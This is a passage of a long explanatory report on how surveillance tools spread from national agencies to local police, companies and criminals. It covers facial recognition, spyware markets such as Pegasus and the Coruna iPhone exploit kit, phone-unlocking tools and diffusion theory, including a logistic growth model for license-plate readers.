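Between 2012 and 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of American stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Workers who received alerts on their phones followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. They searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sued Rite Aid in December 2023. It alleged that the company had never tested the system's accuracy, had filled the watchlist with poor pictures from security cameras and phones, and had barely trained its workers. The system sometimes flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. False alerts were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. The company had not told customers about the cameras and had instructed workers not to mention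 them.

Rite Aid denied the allegations and said it had stopped using the system three years earlier, but it accepted a settlement that banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also had to delete the pictures and any software it had developed from them. Rite Aid had used the system for eight years, and no law had required it to report errors. The company closed its last stores in 2025.

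Madison Square Garden's facial recognition system harmed people by identifying them correctly. In 2022 the venue's owner made a list of lawyers from firms that were suing the company, and guards at its New York venues turned them away. One lawyer was taking her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show at Radio City Music Hall. The company had installed the system to look for security threats. It does not use facial recognition at its Chicago theater, because Illinois law requires consent for collecting face data.

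### Immigration officers' apps

In 2025 federal immigration officers began scanning faces in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. It draws on Homeland Security databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). NEC supplies the technology. Like any face search, the app returns likely candidates. It cannot confirm who somebody is, despite the department's description, according to reporting quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*. Homeland Security put the app into use before completing an independent review or an appeal process. In June 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that the department had used facial recognition on protesters.

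A Homeland Security document describes a version of the department's facial recognition app for local police. An officer photographs someone, and the app compares the face with more than 250 million visa and travel records. It then displays either an instruction not to detain the person or a code for getting more information from Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The officer does not see the underlying records. Homeland Security keeps every picture and its location for 15 years, including pictures of US citizens and of people whose faces match no record. The people photographed receive no notice and cannot refuse, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*.

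The ICE facial recognition app is intended for police who have agreed to make immigration arrests for the federal government. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports about 1,300 participating agencies. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told NPR that the document does not make clear whether an officer needs any suspicion before taking a picture.

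It is also unclear how many local officers have used the app. An earlier version appeared in Google's app store in November 2025 and disappeared soon afterwards, according to 404 Media's *ICE's plan to let cops around the country scan faces*. If the plan goes ahead, local police will again get surveillance technology from a national agency, as they did when agencies lent them cell-site simulators, and town councils will have no purchase to vote on.

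### British shops and streets

Britain has gone further than the United States with live facial recognition, which scans everyone who passes a camera. London police have used it from vans, and police in Cambridge began using it this autumn. Cambridgeshire Police says it automatically deletes the data of people who do not trigger an alert and deletes other alert images within 24 hours. Local councils are now adopting it too. Preston and North Tyneside councils each operate more than 100 facial recognition cameras and scan faces in real time, partly to deter antisocial behavior, according to Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026).

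Many shops use Facewatch, a private company that alerts staff when someone on its watchlist walks in. Two cases show how little shoppers can do about a mistake. Staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London made Warren Rajah abandon his groceries and leave after the system raised an alert about another man. To find out whether he was on the list, Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photo. In Cardiff, a B&M store told Byron Long that he was barred for stealing goods worth £75. On the visit in question he had bought a £7 packet of cat treats, and video showed him paying. Sainsbury's offered Rajah a £75 voucher and B&M offered Long a £25 one, according to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026). Facewatch blamed human error both times. That may be right, but the customer is wronged whether the software or the staff made the mistake, and NIST's tests do not measure what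 a guard does with an alert.

The same alerts will increasingly reach the police. In July 2026 Facewatch planned to notify police about four seconds after a flagged shopper entered a store, as Stan (2026) reports in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*. By November it was introducing the service, which can send police a person's photo without telling that person, according to *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology. A shop worker's suspicion could therefore bring officers to someone who has never been convicted and is not on a police watchlist.

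Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, announced plans in late November to use facial recognition in more than 3,000 shops, according to Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026). The system will search recorded footage instead of scanning everyone at the door, which avoids the kind of instant false alert that sent Rajah out of Sainsbury's. But Tesco will also adopt Auror, a crime intelligence platform that can hold large amounts of data about shoppers.

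## Spyware and phone-hacking tools: from intelligence services to criminals

While plate readers and face searches record what people do in public, spyware and phone-unlocking tools expose what they keep private, such as their messages, photos and conversations near their phones. Veterans of intelligence services built much of the industry that sells these tools, and national governments have been its main customers. American local police bought thousands of phone-unlocking tools but seem to have bought almost no remote spyware, though criminals have obtained some of it.

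### How spyware works and why it wears out

Remote spyware consists of exploits that break into the phone, an implant that does the spying, and servers that deliver both and collect the data the implant sends back.

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a device do something its maker meant to prevent. Attackers usually need a chain of several exploits to take over a modern phone, because the operating system isolates each app so that a flaw in the web browser, for example, does not expose text messages. The first exploit runs the attackers' code inside an app that handles outside material, such as a browser. The later ones break out of that app and take control of the whole system.

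The attackers can then install the implant. It reads messages after the phone has decrypted them, so encrypted messaging apps offer no protection. It can also copy files and turn on the microphone or camera. Some kits add parts to suit the victim. *Coruna*, a page by iVerify, which sells phone security products, describes one that checks which apps the owner has installed and then loads modules for them.

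An exploit works only while the flaw it uses remains on the phone. If the phone's maker does not yet know of the flaw, the exploit is a zero-day. Each use risks revealing the flaw to the maker, for example if researchers examine a victim's phone. Once the maker finds out, it issues an update, and the exploit fails on every phone that installs it.

Buyers' contracts allow for the risk that an exploit will stop working. A Russian broker that bought stolen exploits between 2022 and 2025 paid part of the price up front and promised the rest only if the code kept working, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. In one deal, the seller agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

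Spyware customers therefore depend on their suppliers more than users of the other tools do. A plate reader that a town owns will still read plates if its maker goes bankrupt, but a spyware customer who stops getting new exploits can hack fewer phones after each software update. Old exploits still work on phones that their owners have not updated. They are little use to an intelligence service that wants one particular diplomat's messages, but a thief who will steal from anybody can use them for years.

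### Intelligence veterans and their customers

NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, began in 2010 with an idea based on customer-support software. Two of its founders, Shalev Hulio and Omri Lavie, had run a firm whose software let phone companies' support staff control a customer's handset with the customer's permission. Hulio has said that a European intelligence service saw the product and suggested a different use for it. The third founder, Niv Karmi, came from Israeli intelligence. The New York Times reported in 2022 that nearly everyone on NSO's research teams also had an intelligence background.

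Tal Dilian commanded a technology unit in Israeli military intelligence before founding Intellexa. The company's Predator spyware led to criminal convictions in Greece. Trenchant, which sells exploits only to the US government and its allies, grew out of two Australian firms, Azimuth and Linchpin Labs. It is owned by L3Harris, the company behind the Stingray cell-site simulator. Hacking Team, by contrast, started as an ordinary computer security business in Milan, and the local police were its first spyware customer.

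The best customers of spyware firms are governments that, unlike the richest intelligence services, cannot build their own hacking tools. Mexico became NSO's first customer in 2011 and used its Pegasus spyware in the hunt for the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo. By 2017 at least three federal agencies had spent about $80 million on NSO's products. That year Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that examines phones for spyware, reported that somebody had used Pegasus links to target Mexican journalists, lawyers and anti-corruption campaigners. The targets also included a journalist's teenage son and scientists who supported a tax on sugary drinks.

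Mexican state governments also bought spyware. Hacking Team's internal records, which a hacker published in 2015, show that Mexico was its largest market and that its customers there included several states. Most of them had no legal power to intercept communications, according to R3D, a Mexican digital-rights group. One anonymous US drug enforcement official told reporters in 2020 that corrupt Mexican police sold cartels the use of such tools, but no public record shows how often this happened. The first trial over the use of Pegasus in Mexico ended in an acquittal in January 2024.

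### Poland

Poland's case is better documented because a new government opened its predecessor's files. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau, a national agency, bought Pegasus in 2017 under the Law and Justice party, partly with money from a justice ministry fund for crime victims. Some security services had at first rejected the software as dangerous, and the police had concluded that Polish law gave them no basis to use it. Magdalena Sroka, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, gave parliament this account on December 1, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja śledcza wskazała, kto ponosi polityczną odpowiedzialność za Pegasusa* (2026). The bureau never obtained the security accreditation that the system needed.

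In July 2017 Bogdan Święczkowski, then a senior prosecutor, wrote a legal opinion that the police could use surveillance software under certain conditions. The inquiry regards the opinion as an important step towards a legal basis for Pegasus (Monroy 2026, *Pegasus scandal in Poland*).

Polish agencies targeted more than 500 people with Pegasus, including the head of the main opposition party's 2019 election campaign. Law and Justice says that the agencies used it only against people they legitimately suspected of wrongdoing, and only with a court's approval, according to Notes from Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026). Judges did approve requests, but Sroka said that officials had manipulated the facts in their applications, and that the inquiry found no grounds for using Pegasus against the campaign chief, a judge, a prosecutor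 or the mayor of Sopot. A judge who hears only from the agency has little chance of noticing a false application. By the usual test, the need for court approval made Poland's spies more accountable than American officers who search license-plate records without asking anyone, but it did not protect the opposition.

On December 1, 2026, prosecutors said that nine people faced charges and 44 had the legal status of victims across three separate investigations. The suspects include former heads of the Anti-Corruption Bureau, the domestic intelligence agency, military counterintelligence and the national police. Gazeta.pl's *Afera Pegasusa. Były komendant główny z zarzutami* reports that the former police chief, accused of neglecting his duty, denied the charge and refused to give a statement. Rzeczpospolita's *Zarzuty dla trzech osób z CBA ws. Pegasusa* (2026) reports that in June prosecutors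 charged a serving Anti-Corruption Bureau official with exceeding her powers and certifying false information, and added to the charges against two former officers.

Justice Minister Waldemar Żurek accuses Święczkowski of requesting surveillance of the lawyer Roman Giertych and then receiving weekly reports on Giertych's private and legally privileged conversations. Święczkowski admits that Giertych was under surveillance but denies taking part in spying on Prime Minister Donald Tusk or Tusk's family, according to WP Wiadomości's *"Tusk łże". Święczkowski o Pegasusie i zarzutach premiera* (2026). Tusk, who leads the government making these accusations, says he was a target himself, so court verdicts will be better evidence than political statements.

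### Who could see Poland's data

NSO has long said that only its customers operate Pegasus and that its staff cannot see what the system collects. In October 2026, Polish prosecutors published findings by the domestic intelligence agency that contradict the first claim and cast doubt on the second. According to *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (Smalley, 2026), the manufacturer alone controlled the server that infected phones. The Anti-Corruption Bureau did not have the passwords to many administrator accounts, so it could not check how the system stored and sent data. The data left Poland through an anonymizing network of foreign servers. The manufacturer had full access when it updated the system remotely, and surveillance continued during the updates.

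Tusk went further on December 2, writing that NSO "had full access" to what the previous government had gathered, but he gave no evidence (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). The prosecutors say NSO had technical access, but they cannot tell whether it obtained material from any particular operation. Żurek did not tell parliament whether it had. NSO did not respond to requests for comment.

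Evidence from elsewhere makes the Polish findings more plausible. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told Smalley that documents from WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO support them. Amnesty International says NSO's internal documents show the company running the servers that deliver Pegasus and monitoring customers' systems. A 2025 Amnesty investigation also found evidence that Intellexa could still access its customers' Predator systems remotely.

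On this evidence, Poland had bought access to a tool that the maker partly ran, although Polish officials may have thought they owned it. The maker also decided where the tool would work. Sroka listed six countries that Pegasus could not be used against, among them Russia, Israel and the United States. A company with that much control could in principle also stop a customer from abusing the tool, but it would have to know who the targets were, and NSO says it does not know this.

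### Unlocking phones that police already hold

Police who arrest someone usually end up holding the person's phone. A technician can then connect an unlocking tool, a device or program that typically gets around the limit on wrong passcodes, tries combinations until one works, and copies what is on the phone. The tool collects the contents once, and the owner generally knows that the police have the phone, whereas remote spyware keeps collecting for as long as the owner suspects nothing.

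Cellebrite, the Israeli company that dominates this market, started out making machines that phone shops used to move customers' contacts from an old handset to a new one. It turned to police work in 2007. The FBI still had to pay about $900,000 in 2016 for a way into the iPhone of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The Washington Post later reported that Azimuth, now part of Trenchant, had supplied it. By 2018 Grayshift, a company in Atlanta, was selling police a box called GrayKey for $15,000, which covered 300 unlocks at $50 a phone.

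The FBI had paid for a new attack on one phone model, so the two prices are not quite comparable. But in about two years the capability had gone from a costly national project to something a town could afford. In 2020 Upturn, a nonprofit research group, found from public records that more than 2,000 state and local agencies, about one in nine, had bought phone-unlocking and extraction tools, with buyers in every state. By Mayer's count, only 73 agencies owned a cell-site simulator in 2018.

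Federal grants paid for some of the purchases, and departments without a tool could ask a larger force or a state laboratory to extract a phone's data for them. By Upturn's count, police had carried out hundreds of thousands of extractions since 2015, in cases that included shoplifting, graffiti and marijuana possession as well as murders. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that police normally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, but officers can avoid this requirement by asking the owner to consent. Many departments had no specific policy on using the tools.

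Private individuals have long had a cruder way to read someone else's phone, using monitoring apps that companies sell for a monthly fee. A jealous partner can install one after borrowing the phone and entering the passcode. The apps usually need no exploit because the person installing them already has access. They were developed for the consumer market, with little contribution from national agencies.

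### Why local police hardly bought remote spyware

Spyware firms tried to sell to American police. In 2016 NSO's US arm sent San Diego's police a brochure for Phantom, its version of Pegasus for American phones. A sergeant was impressed but replied that the department could not afford it, according to emails that Vice obtained. New York's police received a demonstration. Emails leaked from Hacking Team show that it also approached local police and prosecutors.

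No public record shows a US town or county force buying remote spyware. This absence of records is weaker evidence than Upturn's count, because police kept cell-site simulators secret for years and could have done the same with spyware. But the simulators eventually appeared in budgets, court cases and council minutes, while local purchases of spyware have not, despite a decade of attention from reporters.

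Price explains much of why police departments use phone-unlocking tools more than remote spyware. In 2016 NSO charged a $500,000 setup fee and $650,000 to monitor ten iPhones, according to The New York Times. That came to $115,000 a phone for the first ten, more than 2,000 times the per-phone cost of the unlocking tool GrayKey two years later. A department can also use an unlocking tool in almost every serious case, because it already has the phone in evidence, but it would need remote spyware only for the few suspects it was still watching.

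Patches also do less harm to the unlocking business than to sellers of remote spyware, which loses its target the day the phone updates. If an update defeats an unlocking tool, police can often keep the phone until the supplier finds a new way in. This has been harder with iPhones since 2024, because they now restart themselves after about three days without use, which locks their data more securely.

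Live interception also requires a wiretap order, which is harder to get than a search warrant. A judge can issue one only for certain crimes, and must find that ordinary methods have failed or probably would fail. Small departments rarely have the staff to listen to a wiretap, but they can ask federal agents for help.

Several national agencies in the United States have bought remote spyware. The Drug Enforcement Administration was a Hacking Team customer. The FBI paid for a Pegasus license to test it and decided in 2021 not to use it in investigations. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract in 2024 with Paragon, another Israeli-founded spyware firm. Remote spyware in the United States has mostly stayed with national agencies, probably more because of cost and convenience than because of any rule aimed at local police. A much cheaper product could change that.

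### The NSA's stolen exploit

Criminals can get the same capabilities without buying them. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members have not been publicly identified, began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. In April 2017 they released EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the agency had reportedly used for more than five years. Four weeks later North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, which scrambled the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom. English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. In June 2017 NotPetya, an attack by Russian military hackers, used the same exploit and caused damage that the US government estimated at $10 billion.

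Microsoft had issued an update a month before the exploit became public, so WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed the update. The tool had lost its value to the NSA as a secret weapon before most of the harm occurred. The loss was also unusually public because anyone could download the code. The next important case involved a tool for hacking iPhones that apparently changed hands in private.

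### Coruna

Coruna is a kit of 23 exploits that form five complete chains, which together work on iPhones running iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google's security researchers came across it three times in 2025, each time with a different user, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026).

| When | Who used it | Whose phones |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of a surveillance company | Carefully chosen targets |
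| Summer 2025 | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of 2025 | Thieves operating from China | Anyone who opened one of many fake finance websites on a vulnerable iPhone |

The Russian group hid the kit on ordinary sites, including those of local services and shops selling industrial equipment. Google worked with Ukraine's computer emergency team to clean up those sites. The thieves built their own sites, such as a fake cryptocurrency exchange that urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. By then the kit did not check visitors' locations.

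The thieves also replaced the implant. Theirs searched notes for phrases such as "bank account" and for the recovery words that give control of a cryptocurrency wallet, and it carried modules for 18 wallet apps. Google would not expect a surveillance company's product to do this. Log messages in the modules were in Chinese, and some comments looked as though an AI model had written them, while the comments in the exploits were in native English. The exploits, which were the difficult part of the tool, had therefore passed from one user to the next, and each user could attach whatever program suited its purpose.

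iVerify estimated that about 42,000 devices were infected. It called this the first known mass attack on iPhones, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026), although Google had reported in 2019 that a few hacked websites were infecting any vulnerable iPhone that visited them. iVerify sells protection against such attacks, so it gains from a large number, but the thieves' methods make one plausible.

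None of the three campaigns, including the one run by the surveillance company's customer, put up-to-date phones at risk. In January 2024, Apple had fixed the newest of the browser flaws the kit used, thirteen months before Google first saw the kit in use. The kit also stopped running if the phone was in Lockdown Mode, an Apple setting for people at high risk of attack. Coruna had lost much of its value to intelligence services by the time Google first found it, but enough people were using old software for the thieves to profit.

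Google does not know how the kit passed between the three groups but suspects a trade in second-hand exploits. On March 18, 2026, two weeks after its Coruna report, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report on DarkSword, a different chain of iPhone exploits that several hacking groups had adopted.

### The evidence for an American origin

Two former L3Harris employees said that the company's Trenchant unit had developed Coruna, at least in part (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*). Both knew the company's iPhone tools and spoke anonymously. L3Harris did not respond. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, said in a webinar that an American origin was "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet." The English comments are consistent with this account, but a developer in Britain or Australia could also have written them.

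Two of Coruna's exploits rely on flaws also used in Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones that the Russian security company Kaspersky uncovered in 2023 and Russian officials blamed on the NSA. This overlap is weaker evidence of a common developer than it may seem, because different developers can use the same flaw, particularly after researchers have described it in public.

Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's equivalent of the NSA, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a separate theft from Trenchant. He had sold at least eight of the company's exploits or exploit components to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. A judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026. Prosecutors did not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day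 exploits*.

Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams copied it to a portable drive, moved it to his own computer and removed anything that identified him or the company. He first wrote to the broker in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and agreed a price of about $240,000. A contract the next year was worth $2 million, roughly what the broker was offering publicly. His contracts promised more than $4 million altogether, and he received at least $1.3 million. The government estimated Trenchant's loss at about $35 million.

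In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker was selling a component of one of its products. That same month Williams became the company's general manager and was put in charge of the internal investigation. Trenchant suspended and then dismissed another employee, who says he stole nothing. In June 2025 Williams signed one more contract, for $500,000, days before he met the FBI to discuss the theft. He confessed in August, after agents showed him their evidence.

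Williams kept selling even after he discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians. On the day he was sentenced, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, which it says resold some of the tools to at least one unnamed, unauthorized user. The public court documents do not identify the exploits, so they do not establish whether Williams was the source of Coruna.

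## What made some tools spread faster than others

Local police were using Palantir's software about a year after the company's first government contract. They took roughly a decade to get their own cell-site simulators, and there is no public record of an American town buying remote spyware. Falling prices, outside funding, shared networks and low dependence on suppliers could each explain part of the difference.

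### Six tools compared

| | License-plate reader | Data fusion platform | Facial recognition search | Remote spyware | Phone-unlocking tool | Cell-site simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First national use | 1979 tests in Britain; late 1990s in the US | 2008 (Palantir) | CIA-linked research from 1964 | 2011 (Pegasus, Mexico) | Unclear; FBI bought an iPhone attack in 2016 | By 1995 (FBI) |
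| First local use | 1997 in London; 2000s in the US | 2009 (California fusion center) | 2001 (Pinellas County) | Milan police; none on record in the US | After 2007 | Lent from 1995, owned from 2006 |
| First private use | Homeowners' associations from 2017; repossession firms, date unclear | 2009 (JPMorgan) | 2012 (Rite Aid) | 2025 (thieves using Coruna) | Phone shops copying contacts, before 2007 | Black market by 2018 |
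| Lag from national to local | About 10 years to reach 2% of US agencies | 1 year | 37 years from first research | None to measure in the US | About 2 years for iPhones | About 11 years to ownership |
| Price then | $20,000 a device (2007) | $7.5 million a year (2011) | $418,000 grant (San Diego, 2007) | $500,000 plus $65,000 a phone (2016) | $900,000 for one phone (2016) | $41,500 to $500,000 (2016) |
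| Price now | $3,000 a camera each year | $95,000 a year (small city, 2025) | $30 a month (PimEyes, 2022) | No recent public price | $50 a phone (2018) | $636,500 to $755,000 (2020) |
| Supplier dependence | Low if owned, high by subscription | Medium | High | Very high | Medium | Medium |
| Need for skilled staff | Low | High to set up, low to use | Low | High | Some training | Some training |
| Need for a large private dataset | Only to trace past movements | No | Yes | No | No | No |

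These are the earliest public dates, so earlier secret use would change the lags. The ratings in the last three rows are judgments. The prices cover different amounts of work, but they clearly fell for every tool except spyware, which has no recent public price, and simulators, which seem to have become more expensive for police.

### Money, organization and word of mouth

In *The diffusion of military power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz uses what he calls adoption capacity theory to explain why some armed forces take up new ways of fighting and others do not. He argues that the spread of an innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organization has to change to use it. An adopter needs the money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change its recruiting, training or operations, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion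 of Military Power*, a summary of his later book.

The theory fits the difference between unlocking tools and spyware well. Spyware costs police far more and also requires them to take on new work.

Federal survey data show how the same two costs affect police agencies of different sizes. *Sheriffs' Offices, Procedures, Policies, and Technology, 2020* (Brooks, 2023) gives the share of American sheriffs' offices that used each tool.

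| Tool | Offices with 500 or more deputies | Offices with 24 or fewer | All offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body-worn cameras | 66% | 65% | 65% |
| Cameras on drones | 66% | 18% | 29% |
| License-plate readers | 90% | 4% | 20% |
| Predictive policing | 79% | 6% | 12% |
| Facial recognition | 31% | 3% | 4% |
| Gunshot detection | 24% | 3% | 4% |

The figures for facial recognition and gunshot detection come from few offices and are rough, but body cameras still stand out because small offices were as likely to have them as large ones. Offices buy the cameras by the deputy, so a small office pays less. Predictive policing software can cost about as much as one plate reader, as it did in Bellingham, but someone has to prepare the data and turn the forecasts into patrols, and few small forces have anyone to do that. In 2007, only 5 percent of police departments serving fewer than 2,500 people used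 computers to find crime hot spots, compared with 92 percent of those serving a million or more, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics.

Size is an awkward measure of an organization's ability to change, because big departments also have more money, so the police figures cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Horowitz's critics raised a similar problem in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. He had tested his theory on suicide bombing, using a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility, and they thought its size would be a better measure.

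The sociologist Everett Rogers argued in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) that most people adopt something new after seeing or talking to others who already have. A few enthusiasts start, the majority follow as word spreads, and growth slows when only reluctant people are left. Adoption goes faster when the new thing has a clear advantage, fits existing habits, is simple and easy to try, and has results others can see.

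Plate readers did well on that last point, because a recovered stolen car is easy to show to a neighboring chief. Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief* reports that the readers increase arrests and recoveries of stolen vehicles. *The Rapid Diffusion of License Plate Readers in US Law Enforcement Agencies* attributes their spread to advocacy by police leaders and the tool's "intuitive appeal" as well as government money. Rogers's account also explains how a tool can spread without good evidence that it prevents crime, since chiefs were copying each other. It is less useful for explaining small departments. They had surely heard of plate readers by 2020, but hardly any had bought one, which suggests that the costs Horowitz describes held them back.

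### Testing the four drivers

Phone unlocking is the best evidence that falling prices help tools spread. It spread widely once it became cheap, while cell-site simulators stayed expensive and rare. Price explains the spread of license plate readers less well, because adoption among large agencies tripled in a decade when the estimated price of a device fell by at most a quarter.

Outside money explains more of that early growth. It may also have lowered the price. The ACLU's *85 Percent Of Law Enforcement Agencies Will Have License Plate Readers* reports that prices fell after federal funding prompted a boom in sales. In a police research group's survey, 85 percent of agencies planned to acquire readers or use more of them, and on average they expected to have readers on a quarter of their vehicles within five years. For a force of 100 officers, which has about 60 cars, that would be 15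 cars. The average large agency ended up with about eight readers, far fewer than agencies had expected.

Outside money also went mostly to forces that were already well off. In 2006 a third of local departments, employing 78 percent of officers, received assets seized in drug cases. The average was nearly $3 million for departments serving a million or more people and less than $40,000 for those serving under 25,000. One plate reader would have used half of a small department's share. Grants cannot explain private adoption, since homeowners' associations bought Flock's cameras with their own money and people pay for PimEyes with a credit card.

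Flock's network of license plate readers probably grew partly because each new member makes it more useful to the others. A town with five cameras can search tens of thousands. But phone-unlocking tools reached about 2,000 agencies without any network. Flock also replaced a large purchase with an annual fee, so its growth isn't a measure of the network's effect alone. A state that let police buy the readers but barred departments from sharing records would be a better test.

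Low dependence on a supplier does not explain well why some tools spread faster among legal buyers. Face search engines, fusion platforms and subscription plate readers stop working, or lose most of their value, when the supplier withdraws, yet they spread faster than the cell-site simulators that police owned outright. Buyers seem to have given this risk little weight when they signed. Dependence did matter when tools were stolen. EternalBlue needed nothing further from the NSA, and Coruna kept working on old phones after its makers lost control of it, but a thief who stole a Flock password would have access only until the company closed the account.

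Six tools are too few to reliably separate the effects of four drivers, especially when one company changed several of them at once. The evidence is strongest for price relative to the buyer's budget, together with how little the buyer has to change.

### A growth curve for plate readers

The logistic curve turns Rogers's pattern into a formula:

p = 1/(1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here p is the share of possible users who have adopted by time t, t0 is the time when half of them have, and k sets the speed. The curve follows from assuming that each year's new adopters are proportional to the share who have the tool multiplied by the share who don't, as if every user had some chance of persuading every non-user. Rearranging gives

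ln(p/(1 - p)) = k(t - t0)

so the logarithm of the odds of having the tool rises in a straight line.

Lum and colleagues found that at least two-thirds of agencies with 100 or more officers had plate readers, after a more than threefold rise in ten years. If the share exactly tripled, it started at about 22 percent, or odds of 2 to 7, and reached odds of 2 to 1. The log-odds then rose from -1.25 to 0.69, so the logistic growth rate k is about 0.2 a year, and the odds grow by roughly a fifth annually. At that rate, reaching 90 percent would take another seven to eight years. Because the rise was more than threefold, the starting share was probably lower and k a little higher.

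This curve can fit any two points exactly, so only other data can test it. The starting point is plausible. In 2007 the country had 624 local departments with at least 100 officers, and 22 percent of those is about 140. That is well below the 400 agencies of all sizes that Government Fleet said owned a reader that year.

The curve fits the 2013 federal survey less well. A department with 100 officers typically serves about 55,000 people, so the closest comparison is with local departments serving 50,000 or more. About 65 percent of those had license plate readers that year, based on combining size groups in the Bureau of Justice Statistics' figures. The curve gives only 38 percent for 2013 if Lum and colleagues' two-thirds figure applies to 2019, when they published, or 48 percent if it applies to 2017. Part of the gap arises because their survey covered other kinds of agency as well as city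 police, and sheriffs' offices lagged behind. In 2020, 61 percent of sheriffs' offices with 100 to 249 deputies had readers, as did 78 percent of those with 250 to 499 and 90 percent of the largest. The curve gives 71 to 78 percent for that year, in the middle of that range.

Nobody can yet check the forecast of about 90 percent for between 2024 and 2027. The Bureau of Justice Statistics was still releasing results from its 2020 survey this May, according to Police and Security News' *BJS Releases Hiring and Retention of State and Local Law Enforcement Officers* (2026).

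A growth rate of k = 0.2 is too high for police departments as a whole. The share using license plate readers rose from 17 percent in 2013 to about 22 percent in 2020, which gives a k of less than 0.05. At that pace, half of departments would not have them until the late 2040s. A survey of a random sample of agencies, summarized by the Office of Justice Programs, found 23 percent using readers, but only 305 of the 500 agencies replied, and those using the readers probably had more reason to reply.

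In 2020, 46 percent of local police departments had fewer than ten officers, according to the Office of Justice Programs. In 2007, the average department serving fewer than 2,500 people had an annual operating budget of $263,000, so a $20,000 license plate reader would have taken nearly 8 percent of it. Departments serving a million or more people averaged $849 million. Many small departments also lacked the equipment that a reader works alongside. In 2013, only half of the smallest departments let officers look up vehicle records by computer in the field. Police in a village with two roads may also learn little from a camera.

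In 2020, about 2,600 local police departments had license plate readers, or 22 percent of the country's roughly 12,000. By August 2026, Flock alone had cameras in more than 6,000 communities. Not every Flock community is a police customer, but after the product changed, small places clearly adopted it faster than the old trend predicted. A logistic curve with a constant k assumes that the tool and its price stay the same, so it predicts poorly once someone finds a cheaper way to sell the same capability.

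### Tools that stalled or stayed national

All six tools in the comparison became publicly known because they spread or because people feared they would. The comparison therefore makes spread look faster and more common than it is.

The federal surveys partly correct for this, since they ask about a technology whether or not it became popular. Gunshot detection, which uses microphones to locate gunfire, had reached half of the police departments serving a million or more people by 2013, but only 4 percent of all departments. In 2020, 4 percent of sheriffs' offices used it. Police departments and sheriffs' offices differ, so this is weak evidence that adoption stalled, but there is no sign of rapid growth. The share of sheriffs' offices using body cameras rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 65 percent in 2020, faster than plate readers ever spread among large agencies.

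Helicopters show how long a capability can stay with large police forces. In 2007 every department serving a million or more people had one, but only 1 percent of all departments did. Helicopters need pilots, mechanics and somewhere to land, and under Horowitz's theory such requirements slow adoption. Small drones then gave police a cheaper but less capable way to see from above. Less than half a percent of local departments used them in 2013, and 29 percent of sheriffs' offices had camera drones in 2020. So a capability that has stopped spreading can start to spread again when someone sells a cheap substitute for part of it.

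Some capabilities have not spread to local agencies. No town police force is known to collect messages in bulk from the internet's main cables, as the NSA does. Remote spyware has spread between national governments, whose intelligence services were better prospects for its sellers than local police. *Surveillance Technology at the Fair*, by Gjesvik, Willers and DeSombre, studied firms that had exhibited at surveillance and arms fairs over twenty years. It found that 75 percent of the likely sellers of interception and hacking tools had marketed them to governments outside their own continent.

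Failures are harder to study than successes. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examines why organizations abandon algorithms, including Rite Aid's face search and a New Zealand identity check whose facial recognition reportedly had a 45 percent failure rate, but it can cover only failures that somebody noticed. A tool that a national agency tried, disliked and never mentioned would not appear in that study or in a police survey, so nobody can say what share of national capabilities eventually spread.

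### Tools that moved upwards

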